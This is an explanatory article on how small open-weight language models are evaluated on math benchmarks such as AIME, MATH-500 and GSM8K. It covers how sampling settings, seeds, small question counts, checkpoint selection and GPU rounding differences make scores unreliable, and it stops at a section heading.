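# Why small open-weight models score unreliably on math benchmarks: seeds, formats and item wording

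## How a math benchmark score is produced

A math benchmark is a fixed set of mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers give the problems to a language model, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model's score is the percentage it got right. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and academic groups use them to argue that a new training method works. A small model's score can rise or fall by many points when an evaluator changes the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer, or only the random numbers the software draws during the run.

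Here, "small" means having up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, though the term has no agreed definition. KDnuggets' *best small language models on hugging face right now*, a guide for people running models on their own machines, stops at 7 billion, a size that one consumer graphics card can still handle. The models are also open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters and run the model with their own settings. This is one reason the same model can have several different scores on the same benchmark.

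### Small models in late 2026, and why people compare them on math

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba offers Qwen3.5 in sizes that include 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement presents two models for phones and laptops, E2B and E4B. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that the E stands for "effective", because the parameter count in the label excludes large lookup tables in each layer. The newest family comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit. *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, describes five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for research on modest hardware. Some models for local use are larger, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

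People choosing a small open-weight model usually see a math score early on. KDnuggets recommends small models partly because Google's older Gemma 3 4B scored 89.2% on a set of school math problems. Qwen lists results from HMMT, a student math tournament, for its 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, which scored 74.0 and 83.2 on the February 2025 round. Math is well suited to comparing models because a program can check a final number instantly, whereas proofs and essays still need a careful reader.

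Researchers also use the scores to check quickly whether a new method helps, and small models are convenient for these tests because they cost little to train. Ai2 applied reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, directly to its 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro. According to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026), a Japanese report on the release, the model's score rose from 37.4% to 77.3% on MATH-500 and from 1.5% to 14.5% on AIME 2026, a harder benchmark. Such a training run takes less than seven hours on a single multi-GPU machine for the sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters.

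### Four benchmarks

GSM8K is the easiest of the four benchmarks that recur in the cases below. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had human writers compose 8,500 grade-school word problems and set about 1,000 of them aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the answer is a single number. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints a typical training problem, in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The question is how many she sold altogether, and the answer is 72.

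MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics. Its answers can be fractions, coordinates or algebraic expressions, so a correct answer can often be written in several ways.

The other two are real contests for American high-school students. The AMC 2023 set has 40 questions from that year's American Mathematics Competitions. Strong students go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, which has 30 questions a year in two papers of 15. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Contest problems are hard and well edited, but they appear online soon after the exam and can then end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to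 adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 questions than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points.

### One question, from prompt to mark

To test a model on the question about Natalia's clips, an evaluator starts with the bare text of the problem and decides what to put around it. Some evaluators add a few solved examples in front. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) instructed models to think step by step and end with a set sentence that holds the answer in a box, written \boxed{72} in the typesetting language LaTeX, so that the marking program can find it. Evaluators can also choose whether to request the box. For MathVision, a benchmark of math problems with pictures, Qwen gave its own model one fixed prompt that requests a box, and for competing models reported the better of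 two runs, one with the box and one without.

The evaluator next chooses whether to send the question plain or in the chat template, the special markers used around messages in the model's training. These mark the start of the user's turn, the model's reply and, in many recent models, a stretch of reasoning before the final answer. Models trained to follow instructions generally need the template, but a base model, which is trained only to continue text, may do well without it. Qwen3.5-4B produces long reasoning by default, and the evaluator can turn this thinking mode off through the template.

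The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Suppose the text so far is "In May she sold", and the model gives "24" a probability of 60%, "half" 30% and "96" 10% (treating each as one token). Three settings determine how the software chooses among them.

Temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, then rescales them so they add up to 1. At T = 1 they don't change. At T = 0.5 the three become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p removes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.8 and T = 1, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches at least 80%, here "24" and "half", and discards "96".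 The seed fixes the random draw among the remaining tokens.

If the evaluator sets top-p to 1 instead, all three tokens stay in the draw. With one seed the model draws "24" and answers 72. With another it may draw "96", then probably add 48 and 96 and answer 144. Every token depends on those before it, so a single unlucky draw can make the final answer wrong. This rarely happens when a model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, but small models working on contest problems often spread it over several.

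For Qwen3.5-4B in thinking mode, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on general tasks. With thinking off, it recommends 0.7 and 0.8 for general tasks but 1.0 and 0.95 for reasoning tasks. An evaluator may follow each maker's recommendations, as Balunovic and colleagues did, or use the same settings for all models. Following the recommendations tests each model as its maker intended. Using the same settings removes one difference between the models but may suit some of them better than others.

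The evaluator must also limit how many tokens the model can generate. Natalia's problem needs well under a hundred, but a small model in thinking mode can use tens of thousands on an AIME question. If the model reaches the limit first, its output ends before the boxed answer and normally counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Qwen's code examples set the limit at 81,920 tokens with thinking on and 32,768 with it off.

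Finally, a small program called an answer checker finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the reference. Strict extraction accepts only an answer in the agreed form. Flexible extraction typically takes the last number it finds, so it would take 24 instead of 72 if the model ended with "72 in all, 48 in April and 24 in May". *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used both methods and chose one version of GSM8K over others because it had better parsing rules. Balunovic and colleagues used a checker that turns the boxed text into a mathematical expression and tests whether it equals the reference, so 1/2 and 0.5 both pass. A second language model also judges the answer, and a person reviews every case where it disagrees with the checker. They thought this was necessary on a 30-question exam because even a minor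 checker error can distort the result.

### From marks to a score

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of questions the model answers correctly with one attempt at each. Because results can differ between attempts, many evaluators have the model answer every question k times and average the results, which gives mean@k (also written avg@k). A question the model gets right in three of four attempts then contributes 0.75. Pass@k instead counts a question as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, so it comes out higher.

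In practice, pass@1 can mean either the score from a single attempt at each question or the average score over several attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected the settings used to evaluate 21 published reasoning models on AIME 2024. The number of attempts per question ranged from 1 to 64, the temperature from 0 to 0.7 and the token limit from 3,000 to 32,768. Two pass@1 scores may therefore come from quite different procedures.

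### How far chance alone can move a score

Even with every setting fixed, a score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Its precision is measured by the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. Miller (2024) applies this to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger supply of similar questions and calculating how much the score would vary between draws.

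Let p be the probability that the model gets a randomly drawn question right, and mark a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The average mark is p. The average of the squared marks is also p, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The variance of one mark is the average square minus the square of the average, p − p², or p(1 − p). For n independent questions the variances add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

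SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that scores 30% on the 30 questions of one AIME has p = 0.3 and n = 30. The formula gives √(0.21/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. For a model that scores 50% on MATH-500 it gives √(0.25/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the AIME score is compatible with anything from about 14% to 46%. (With so few questions the interval is itself only approximate.)

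| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question | Standard error at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 points | 7.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K, test part | about 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.6 points |

Repeated attempts reduce run-to-run noise but not the noise that comes from having these 30 questions and not others. Counting four attempts at 30 questions as 120 answers gives a standard error of 4.2 points for p = 0.3. Balunovic and colleagues computed their intervals this way, but Miller advises against it because four answers to the same question are not independent. The standard error falls to 4.2 points only if all the questions are equally hard for the model. If the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest, the extra attempts add no information and the standard error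 stays at 8.4 points. Real exams lie somewhere between these two cases.

By this formula, each of the two Olmicro scores on MATH-500 has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance in the choice of questions cannot explain the rise of about 40 points. Local Model Watch also reports that a version of the 2.7-billion-parameter model, after further training on worked solutions, reached 35% on AIME 2026, close behind the 38.9% of Qwen3.5-4B. The gap is little more than one question, and each score has a standard error of almost 9 points by the same simple formula. Averaging over attempts and comparing the models question by question would both narrow the uncertainty, but the two percentages alone do not show which model is better at such problems.

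## Re-running 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, along with several small models trained on R1's written solutions. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill-1.5B), solved more than a quarter of the AIME 2024 questions. Other groups soon applied reinforcement learning to it to raise its score. Luo, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that their version, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, scored 43.1%, 14.3 points above R1-Distill-1.5B and above the 40.0% they listed for OpenAI's o1-preview. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, presented the Open-RS models, which they judged to rival or exceed DeepScaleR at a fraction of the cost.

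In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran these models and 28 others under one procedure. They used rented machines with the same graphics card, one evaluation program and a token limit of 32,768 for most models, and they chose the best temperature and top-p for each model. They ran every model ten times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with a different evaluation seed each time, and three times on the larger benchmarks.

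### Reported and re-measured gains

The table lists R1-Distill-1.5B and seven models that other groups made from it with reinforcement learning. The first number is the average score over ten runs. The number after ± is the standard deviation across those runs, the typical distance between one run's score and the average.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
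| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Averaging ten runs divides the run-to-run standard deviation by √10, so R1-Distill-1.5B's score of 28.7 has a standard error of about 1.5 points from run-to-run noise. Open-RS2 scores 2.6 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is 2.9, so Open-RS2 may be no better than the model it started from. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and a third benchmark. DeepScaleR scores 8.3 points higher than R1-Distill-1.5B, with a standard error of 2.6, and seed variation alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

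Hochlehnert and colleagues state their case more strongly than this in places. A chart at the front of their paper shows the re-measured averages inside the range of R1-Distill-1.5B's single runs, and they conclude in the caption that the newer methods do not significantly outperform it. But an average of ten runs should be compared with the spread of such averages, which is about a third as wide as the spread of single runs. In the detailed discussion, they credit DeepScaleR with a robust and significant improvement. They count STILL-3 among the models without one, even though its six-point lead on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times its standard error. On AIME 2025 that lead shrinks to 1.7 points, and FastCuRL's shrinks from 7.6 to 4.7. They interpret such drops as overfitting, meaning that the training or the choices around it had favoured the older exam.

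DeepScaleR's gain also shrank, though for different reasons on different benchmarks. Minerva and OlympiadBench are two larger sets of problems.

| Benchmark | Start and result, Luo and colleagues | Gain | Start and result, re-measured | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.8 → 43.1 | 14.3 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 8.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.9 → 73.6 | 10.7 | 71.5 → 76.2 | 4.7 |
| MATH-500 | 82.8 → 87.8 | 5.0 | 84.9 → 87.8 | 2.9 |
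| Minerva | 26.5 → 30.2 | 3.7 | 30.5 → 31.0 | 0.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.3 → 50.0 | 6.7 | 52.4 → 55.5 | 3.1 |

On AIME 2024 the two teams agree about the starting model and disagree about DeepScaleR. On the other four benchmarks DeepScaleR did as well as Luo and colleagues had reported or better, and the gain shrank because R1-Distill-1.5B scored higher than they had found. (The AMC row may not compare like with like. Hochlehnert and colleagues used 40 questions, while other work, such as *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), uses a set of 83 under the same name.)

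The paper concludes more broadly that reinforcement learning adds little to distilled models like R1-Distill-1.5B, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, brings large gains that carry over to new exams. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions, which produced OpenThinker-7B, did raise its average score from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on AIME 2025. But R1-Distill-1.5B had already been trained on R1's solutions before reinforcement learning, so the two methods did not have the same room for improvement. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of models without that training, including Qwen2.5-Math, whose low starting scores pose a separate problem.

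### Why a fixed model's score changes from run to run

In a separate experiment, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. Six had 1.5 billion parameters: R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepScaleR, II-Thought and the three Open-RS models. The other three had 7 billion: R1-Distill-7B, S1.1-7B and OpenThinker-7B. All ran at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on the same type of graphics card. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023.

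A seed can only change the result on questions that the model solves some of the time. For example, two models could both average 30% on a 30-question exam. If the first always solves the same nine questions and no others, it scores exactly 30% with every seed. If the second has a 30% chance on each question, it also solves nine on average, but may solve six in one run and twelve in the next. Small models behave partly like the second model on contest problems, because they can solve many of the questions, but not reliably.

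The standard error formula for a single run, √(p(1 − p)/n), covers both this variation and the variation that comes from which questions are on the exam. To separate them, let p_i be the probability that the model solves question i in one attempt, and let p be the average of the p_i. One attempt at question i has variance p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero if the model always or never solves the question, and largest, at 0.25, if it solves it half the time. Averaged over the questions, the variance is

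mean of p_i(1 − p_i) = p − mean of p_i²

The p_i also differ from one another, because some questions are easier for the model than others. Their variance is

variance of p_i = mean of p_i² − p²

When the two lines are added, the mean of p_i² cancels and p − p² remains, which is p(1 − p). Dividing by the number of questions n gives

p(1 − p)/n = (mean of p_i(1 − p_i))/n + (variance of p_i)/n

The first term on the right is run-to-run noise, the variation in scores when the same model answers the same questions again. The second is question-sampling noise, the variation that would appear if the examiners had written 30 other questions of the same kind. Changing the seed does not reveal question-sampling noise.

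R1-Distill-1.5B has an accuracy of 0.287 on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, so the total standard deviation of its score is √(0.287 × 0.713/30) = 0.083, or 8.3 points. The ten runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which estimates the part due to the seed. Because variances add, the part due to question sampling is √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Roughly a third of the variance therefore comes from the seed and two thirds from the choice of questions. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the question-sampling part could reasonably be anywhere from about 6 to 7.5 points.

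A simple model of the exam produces nearly the same numbers. Suppose R1-Distill-1.5B always solves five of the 30 questions, never solves 17, and has an even chance on the other eight. It would then average 30%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points across runs. The true probabilities are surely less tidy, but the example shows roughly how few uncertain questions are needed to move a score this much.

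DeepScaleR's training seems to have acted mainly on undecided questions. In another comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured its lead over R1-Distill-1.5B in pass@k, where one success in k attempts is enough. On AIME 2024 the lead was 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. Given ten tries, the starting model solved almost as many questions as DeepScaleR, which suggests that the training mostly made success more dependable. The pattern was weaker on AIME 2025, where the lead went from 4.4 points to 2.2. (That 4.4 is itself well below the 8.0 in the main results, another sign of how loosely such exams pin down a difference.)

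The formula also explains a discrepancy in the paper. The text gives the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, but most of the AIME 2024 deviations in the main results lie between 3 and 9, and none reaches 10. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation between its runs is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and reaches that only if the model has an even chance on every question. A true standard deviation of 15 is therefore impossible on this exam. Fifteen points makes sense as the gap between a high run and a low one, since the best and worst of twenty runs typically lie about 3.7 standard deviations apart, or 18 points for R1-Distill-1.5B. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods for reasoning models, uses the number this way, reporting a spread of up to fifteen points between two seeds.

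### How much averaging helps

Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged one to ten runs and found that the variation had fallen sharply by ten runs, which they recommend as a minimum. For *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), researchers had R1-Distill-1.5B answer every AIME 2025 question 512 times, then drew repeatedly from these answers to see how much averages of different sizes would vary. Averages of 16 attempts still spread over several points, and the study recommends at least 64.

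With R1-Distill-1.5B's figures for AIME 2024, the calculation comes out as follows.

| Attempts per question | Run-to-run noise | Question-sampling noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 6.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |

Later measurements agree with the column for run-to-run noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports AIME 2024 averages of 32 attempts for three fixed models, each under three evaluation seeds. One model scored 44.6, 46.5 and 44.2. The models' standard deviations across seeds were between 0.7 and 1.2 points, and dividing 4.8 by √32 predicts 0.85. *Stepwise Think-Critique* used eight attempts per question and found that a single evaluation on AIME 2024 typically varied by about 2 to 6 points, depending on the measure.

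Whether the remaining 6.7 points matter depends on the claim. Ten or more runs are enough to establish that DeepScaleR beats R1-Distill-1.5B on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. To claim that it is better at contest mathematics, one has to allow for the choice of questions, and here the second exam is worth more than extra seeds. DeepScaleR also led on AIME 2025, which is the best evidence that its gain is real. (Part of the question-sampling noise cancels when two models answer the same questions, since an exam that happens to be easy helps both.)

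Scores can vary little between seeds and still be imprecise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of Qwen3-VL-8B with different seeds. The standard deviations were below half a point on all five tasks, as expected at temperature zero. The paper cautions against using these figures to decide whether two models differ, because they leave out the larger source of uncertainty, the choice of test items.

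### The best of several runs

Reporting the best of several runs biases a score upwards. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of twenty 1.87. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, the best of ten runs would score roughly 36%, which is about 7 points above the model's mean and within a point or so of DeepScaleR's average. A team that compared its best run of ten with an ordinary run of the starting model could therefore report a gain of about 7 points even if its training had no effect.

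This bias can arise without any intent to mislead. Training produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and it seems natural to report the best one. *PreSO* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Qwen3 models and reported, for each method and benchmark, the highest 12-attempt average among the checkpoints evaluated. The untrained model has only one version, so its score is not raised by this selection. The figures in a method's row can also come from different checkpoints, in which case no single model achieved that row's average.

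The likely size of the selection effect depends on the number of checkpoints. With run-to-run noise like R1-Distill-1.5B's, an average of 12 attempts has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 2 points too high on a 30-question exam. On Qwen3-8B, the weakest rival method gained 1.9 points over the untrained model, averaged over five benchmarks, and selection might explain a good part of that. It cannot explain the 10.0-point gain that Yang and colleagues report for their own method. They also report results for the last checkpoint of every run, which involves no selection, and their method still has the highest average at all three model sizes.

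Lucky evaluation seeds do not fully explain the claims of early 2025 either. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per question and that Dang and Ngo averaged 32. An average of 16 runs of DeepScaleR and an average of 10 should differ by about 2.7 points by chance, but the reported and re-measured scores differ by 6.1. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in settings or from the choice of checkpoint. Dang and Ngo describe rapid gains in the first 50 to 100 training steps and a decline afterwards, so their score depended heavily on when training stopped. The published figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

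### Temperature, token limits and software

Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9, and averaged over seeds at each step. A single model's average score differed by up to 15 points between temperatures. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between runs, so an evaluator who lowers the temperature to get repeatable results will tend to measure a lower score. Varying top-p from 0 to 1 at a temperature of 0.8 changed averages by up to 8 points, and higher values generally improved the score without adding variation between runs.

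They advise finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. This is fair to models that need unusual settings, but it brings back the bias from picking the highest score. Even if temperature had no effect on R1-Distill-1.5B, the best of eleven ten-run averages would be about 2.4 points above the true score. Choosing the settings on questions that aren't in the final test avoids this bias.

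A low token limit reduced the scores of every model tested, most on problems that need long solutions. Answers close to 32,000 tokens long were almost always wrong, mainly because the limit cut them off. Among finished answers, longer ones were also wrong more often, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Models tend to write longer answers to questions they cannot solve, so raising the limit fixes only some of the long answers.

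The study compared three versions of the prompt: a math instruction inside the chat template, the bare question inside the template, and the question with no template. Models scored highest with the first. Leaving out the template lowered scores, particularly for models trained to follow instructions.

The hardware and software used to run the models also affected the scores. The team evaluated the same models on five computer clusters with different graphics cards and memory. On AIME 2024, the scores of an Open-RS model differed by up to 8 points between clusters, and those of R1-Distill-7B by up to 6. Graphics cards differ slightly in how they round numbers, which can change a token and then the rest of the answer. But seed noise must account for some of the gap. Even on five identical clusters, ten-run averages of an Open-RS model would typically span 3 to 6 points. The comparison shows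 that a score can fail to reproduce on another machine, but it does not isolate how much of the difference the machine causes.

The results for evaluation frameworks, the programs that send the questions and mark the answers, are less clear than the accompanying text suggests. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 on AIME 2024 with both LightEval and Evalchemy, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2 with LightEval and 17.7 with Evalchemy. The text describes such differences as generally small, at 1 to 2 points, but S1.1-7B's scores differ by 4.5 points, more than half the gain measured for DeepScaleR. However, each score is an average over only three seeds. Judging by the spread of S1.1-7B's runs in the main results, the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the frameworks may not differ at all. In those main results, S1.1-7B averaged 19.0 over ten runs with LightEval, which is between the two scores.

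Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend that evaluators run small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and report the standard deviation along with the mean. They also recommend tuning the sampling settings, setting a generous token limit and using the model's own chat template. The answer checker should recognise equivalent expressions rather than require an exact text match. They ask researchers to publish their code, prompts and model outputs, and they released their own in a software container that reproduces the set-up on a rented machine.

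### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

Ten runs of DeepScaleR measure how good that one model is, but not whether the same training recipe would produce an equally good model again, because training also involves chance. The training seed sets, for example, the order in which the model sees its problems, and a different seed leads to different parameters. The comparisons of R1-Distill-1.5B with its successors are therefore stronger evidence about the released models, each the product of one training run, than about the methods used to train them.

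Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, varied both training and evaluation seeds. They trained Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, in this case the full solution to each problem. They used three training seeds and tested the three resulting models with the same evaluation seed. They then tested the first trained model and the untrained model with three evaluation seeds each. The scores are AIME 2024 averages over eight attempts per question.

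| What varied | Seed 42 | Seed 1024 | Seed 65536 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 45.8 | 49.2 | 41.7 | 7.5 points |
| Evaluation seed, trained model | 45.8 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 3.8 points |
| Evaluation seed, untrained model | 43.8 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 4.6 points |

The untrained model scored 43.8 with the same evaluation seed. The first training run appears to raise that score by 2.0 points and the third appears to lower it by 2.1, so a team that trained only once could have published either a gain or a loss.

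Some of the 7.5-point range is evaluation noise, because each trained model's answers also vary by chance from one evaluation to the next. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other variants of the method, which allows a better estimate. Across the six trained models and the untrained one, the standard deviation between evaluation seeds on AIME 2024 is about 1.9 points. Three scores with that much noise typically span about 3 points, less than half of the 7.5. But 7.5 points was also the widest range among the six variants. Across all six variants, the standard deviation between training seeds is about 2.5 points, and evaluation noise accounts for a little over half of that variance (1.9² against 2.5²).

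With more questions, the extra spread from training seeds is no longer visible. Average scores over four exams, with 120 questions in all, ranged from 34.6 to 35.9 across the three training seeds and from 35.3 to 36.8 across the three evaluation seeds on one trained model.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a similar result using a different method. It groups problems by difficulty, based on how often a model solves them, and examines why the groups change when the model is trained again with a new seed. With 32 answers per problem, the groups from two training runs overlapped by 75.1% on average (the problems in both groups as a share of those in either). Two evaluations of the same model overlapped by only 79.8%, so repeating the test reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that had seemed to come from training. With 128 answers per problem, the figure was about 74%, from a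 single pair of training runs.

Training seeds can still matter a great deal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used greedy decoding on a fixed benchmark, so the test involved no random draws. Only the training seed changed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of trained parameters. The sampling error for about 1,000 items was 3.4 points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. On a 30-question exam with a few attempts per question, a training effect of a few points is hard to tell apart from test noise. Detecting it takes several training runs, each with many evaluation seeds.

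## The same model on different graphics cards

A model's score can change when the evaluator switches to another type of graphics card (GPU), uses four cards instead of two, or sends the questions in larger groups. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which draws no random numbers, so the model should always give the same answer to the same question. The test on five computer clusters by Hochlehnert and colleagues gave some evidence of this, but it did not separate the effect of the hardware from seed noise.

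### From a rounding error to a different answer

The differences start with rounding. Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 258:

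(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps 11 binary digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24. Both give 258 in either order, but the order can still change the result when numbers need more digits than the format keeps.

To choose one token, a model computes a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms. Small programs called kernels divide this work among the GPU's cores. When the GPU processes a large batch of questions at once, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several of them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a sum of 100 numbers that the cores compute as five groups of 20 before adding the five results. Spreading a model over more GPUs splits the sums further, and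 another type of GPU may need different kernels. Each arrangement adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds at different points.

This usually changes the token probabilities very little, but a small change can alter which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose it instead. The two answers then diverged because the model was continuing from different text.

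Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The full 1,000-token answers came in 80 different versions.

### Four models in twelve setups

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues measured how benchmark scores change with GPU type, number of GPUs, batch size and number format. They tested two reasoning models, R1-Distill-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two ordinary instruction-following models. Each model ran with greedy decoding in twelve setups, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated every setup in all three number formats. The token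 limit was 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the twelve setups, in points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
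| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On the three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the standard deviations were between 0.4 and 2.3 points in BF16 and below 0.8 in FP32.

The largest variation in accuracy that the paper's abstract reports, up to 9%, is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst scores is wider. On the six A100 setups alone, R1-Distill-7B scored between 36.7% and 53.3% on AIME 2024, or 11 to 16 questions out of 30.

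Still, 9.2 points probably overstates the typical spread. It is about the largest spread to expect from 30 independent questions, and much of it comes from the L40S cards, where the standard deviation was 11.8 points, against 5.4 on the A100s. The L40S cards do not seem less stable, since token probabilities varied slightly less on them. With only six setups per card, chance could explain the difference in standard deviation.

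The 9,000-token difference in answer length reported in the abstract is also a standard deviation. Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of answer length across setups for each question. For R1-Distill-7B, it averaged 9,190 tokens on AIME and 2,774 on MATH-500, compared with 211 and 53 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The large variation in R1-Distill-7B suggests that some answers finished normally in one setup and ran to the token limit in another.

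Both models' texts diverged on every AIME question in BF16, on average within the first hundred tokens, so divergence alone does not explain why R1-Distill-7B's score was so much less stable. As with a change of seed, a different text can change the score only on questions that the model solves some of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct probably has few such questions, since it solves about 11% of AIME questions on average.

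In FP16, R1-Distill-7B's answers on AIME began to diverge at about token 430 rather than token 46, but they still diverged on every question, and the score still varied by 5.7 points. In FP32, no answers diverged.

Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling on the A100s, comparing scores averaged over 16 or 64 attempts per AIME question across six setups. For R1-Distill-7B, the standard deviation across setups was 0.8 to 1.7 points with 16 attempts and 0.4 to 0.7 with 64, depending on the format. They conclude that limited precision adds variance beyond the intended randomness. But new seeds alone would produce about as much variation, since R1-Distill-1.5B's run-to-run noise of 4.8 points shrinks to 1.2 with 16 attempts and 0.6 with 64. Rounding differences seem to act like a change of seed, in which case averaging over many attempts reduces the noise from both.

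### LayerCast

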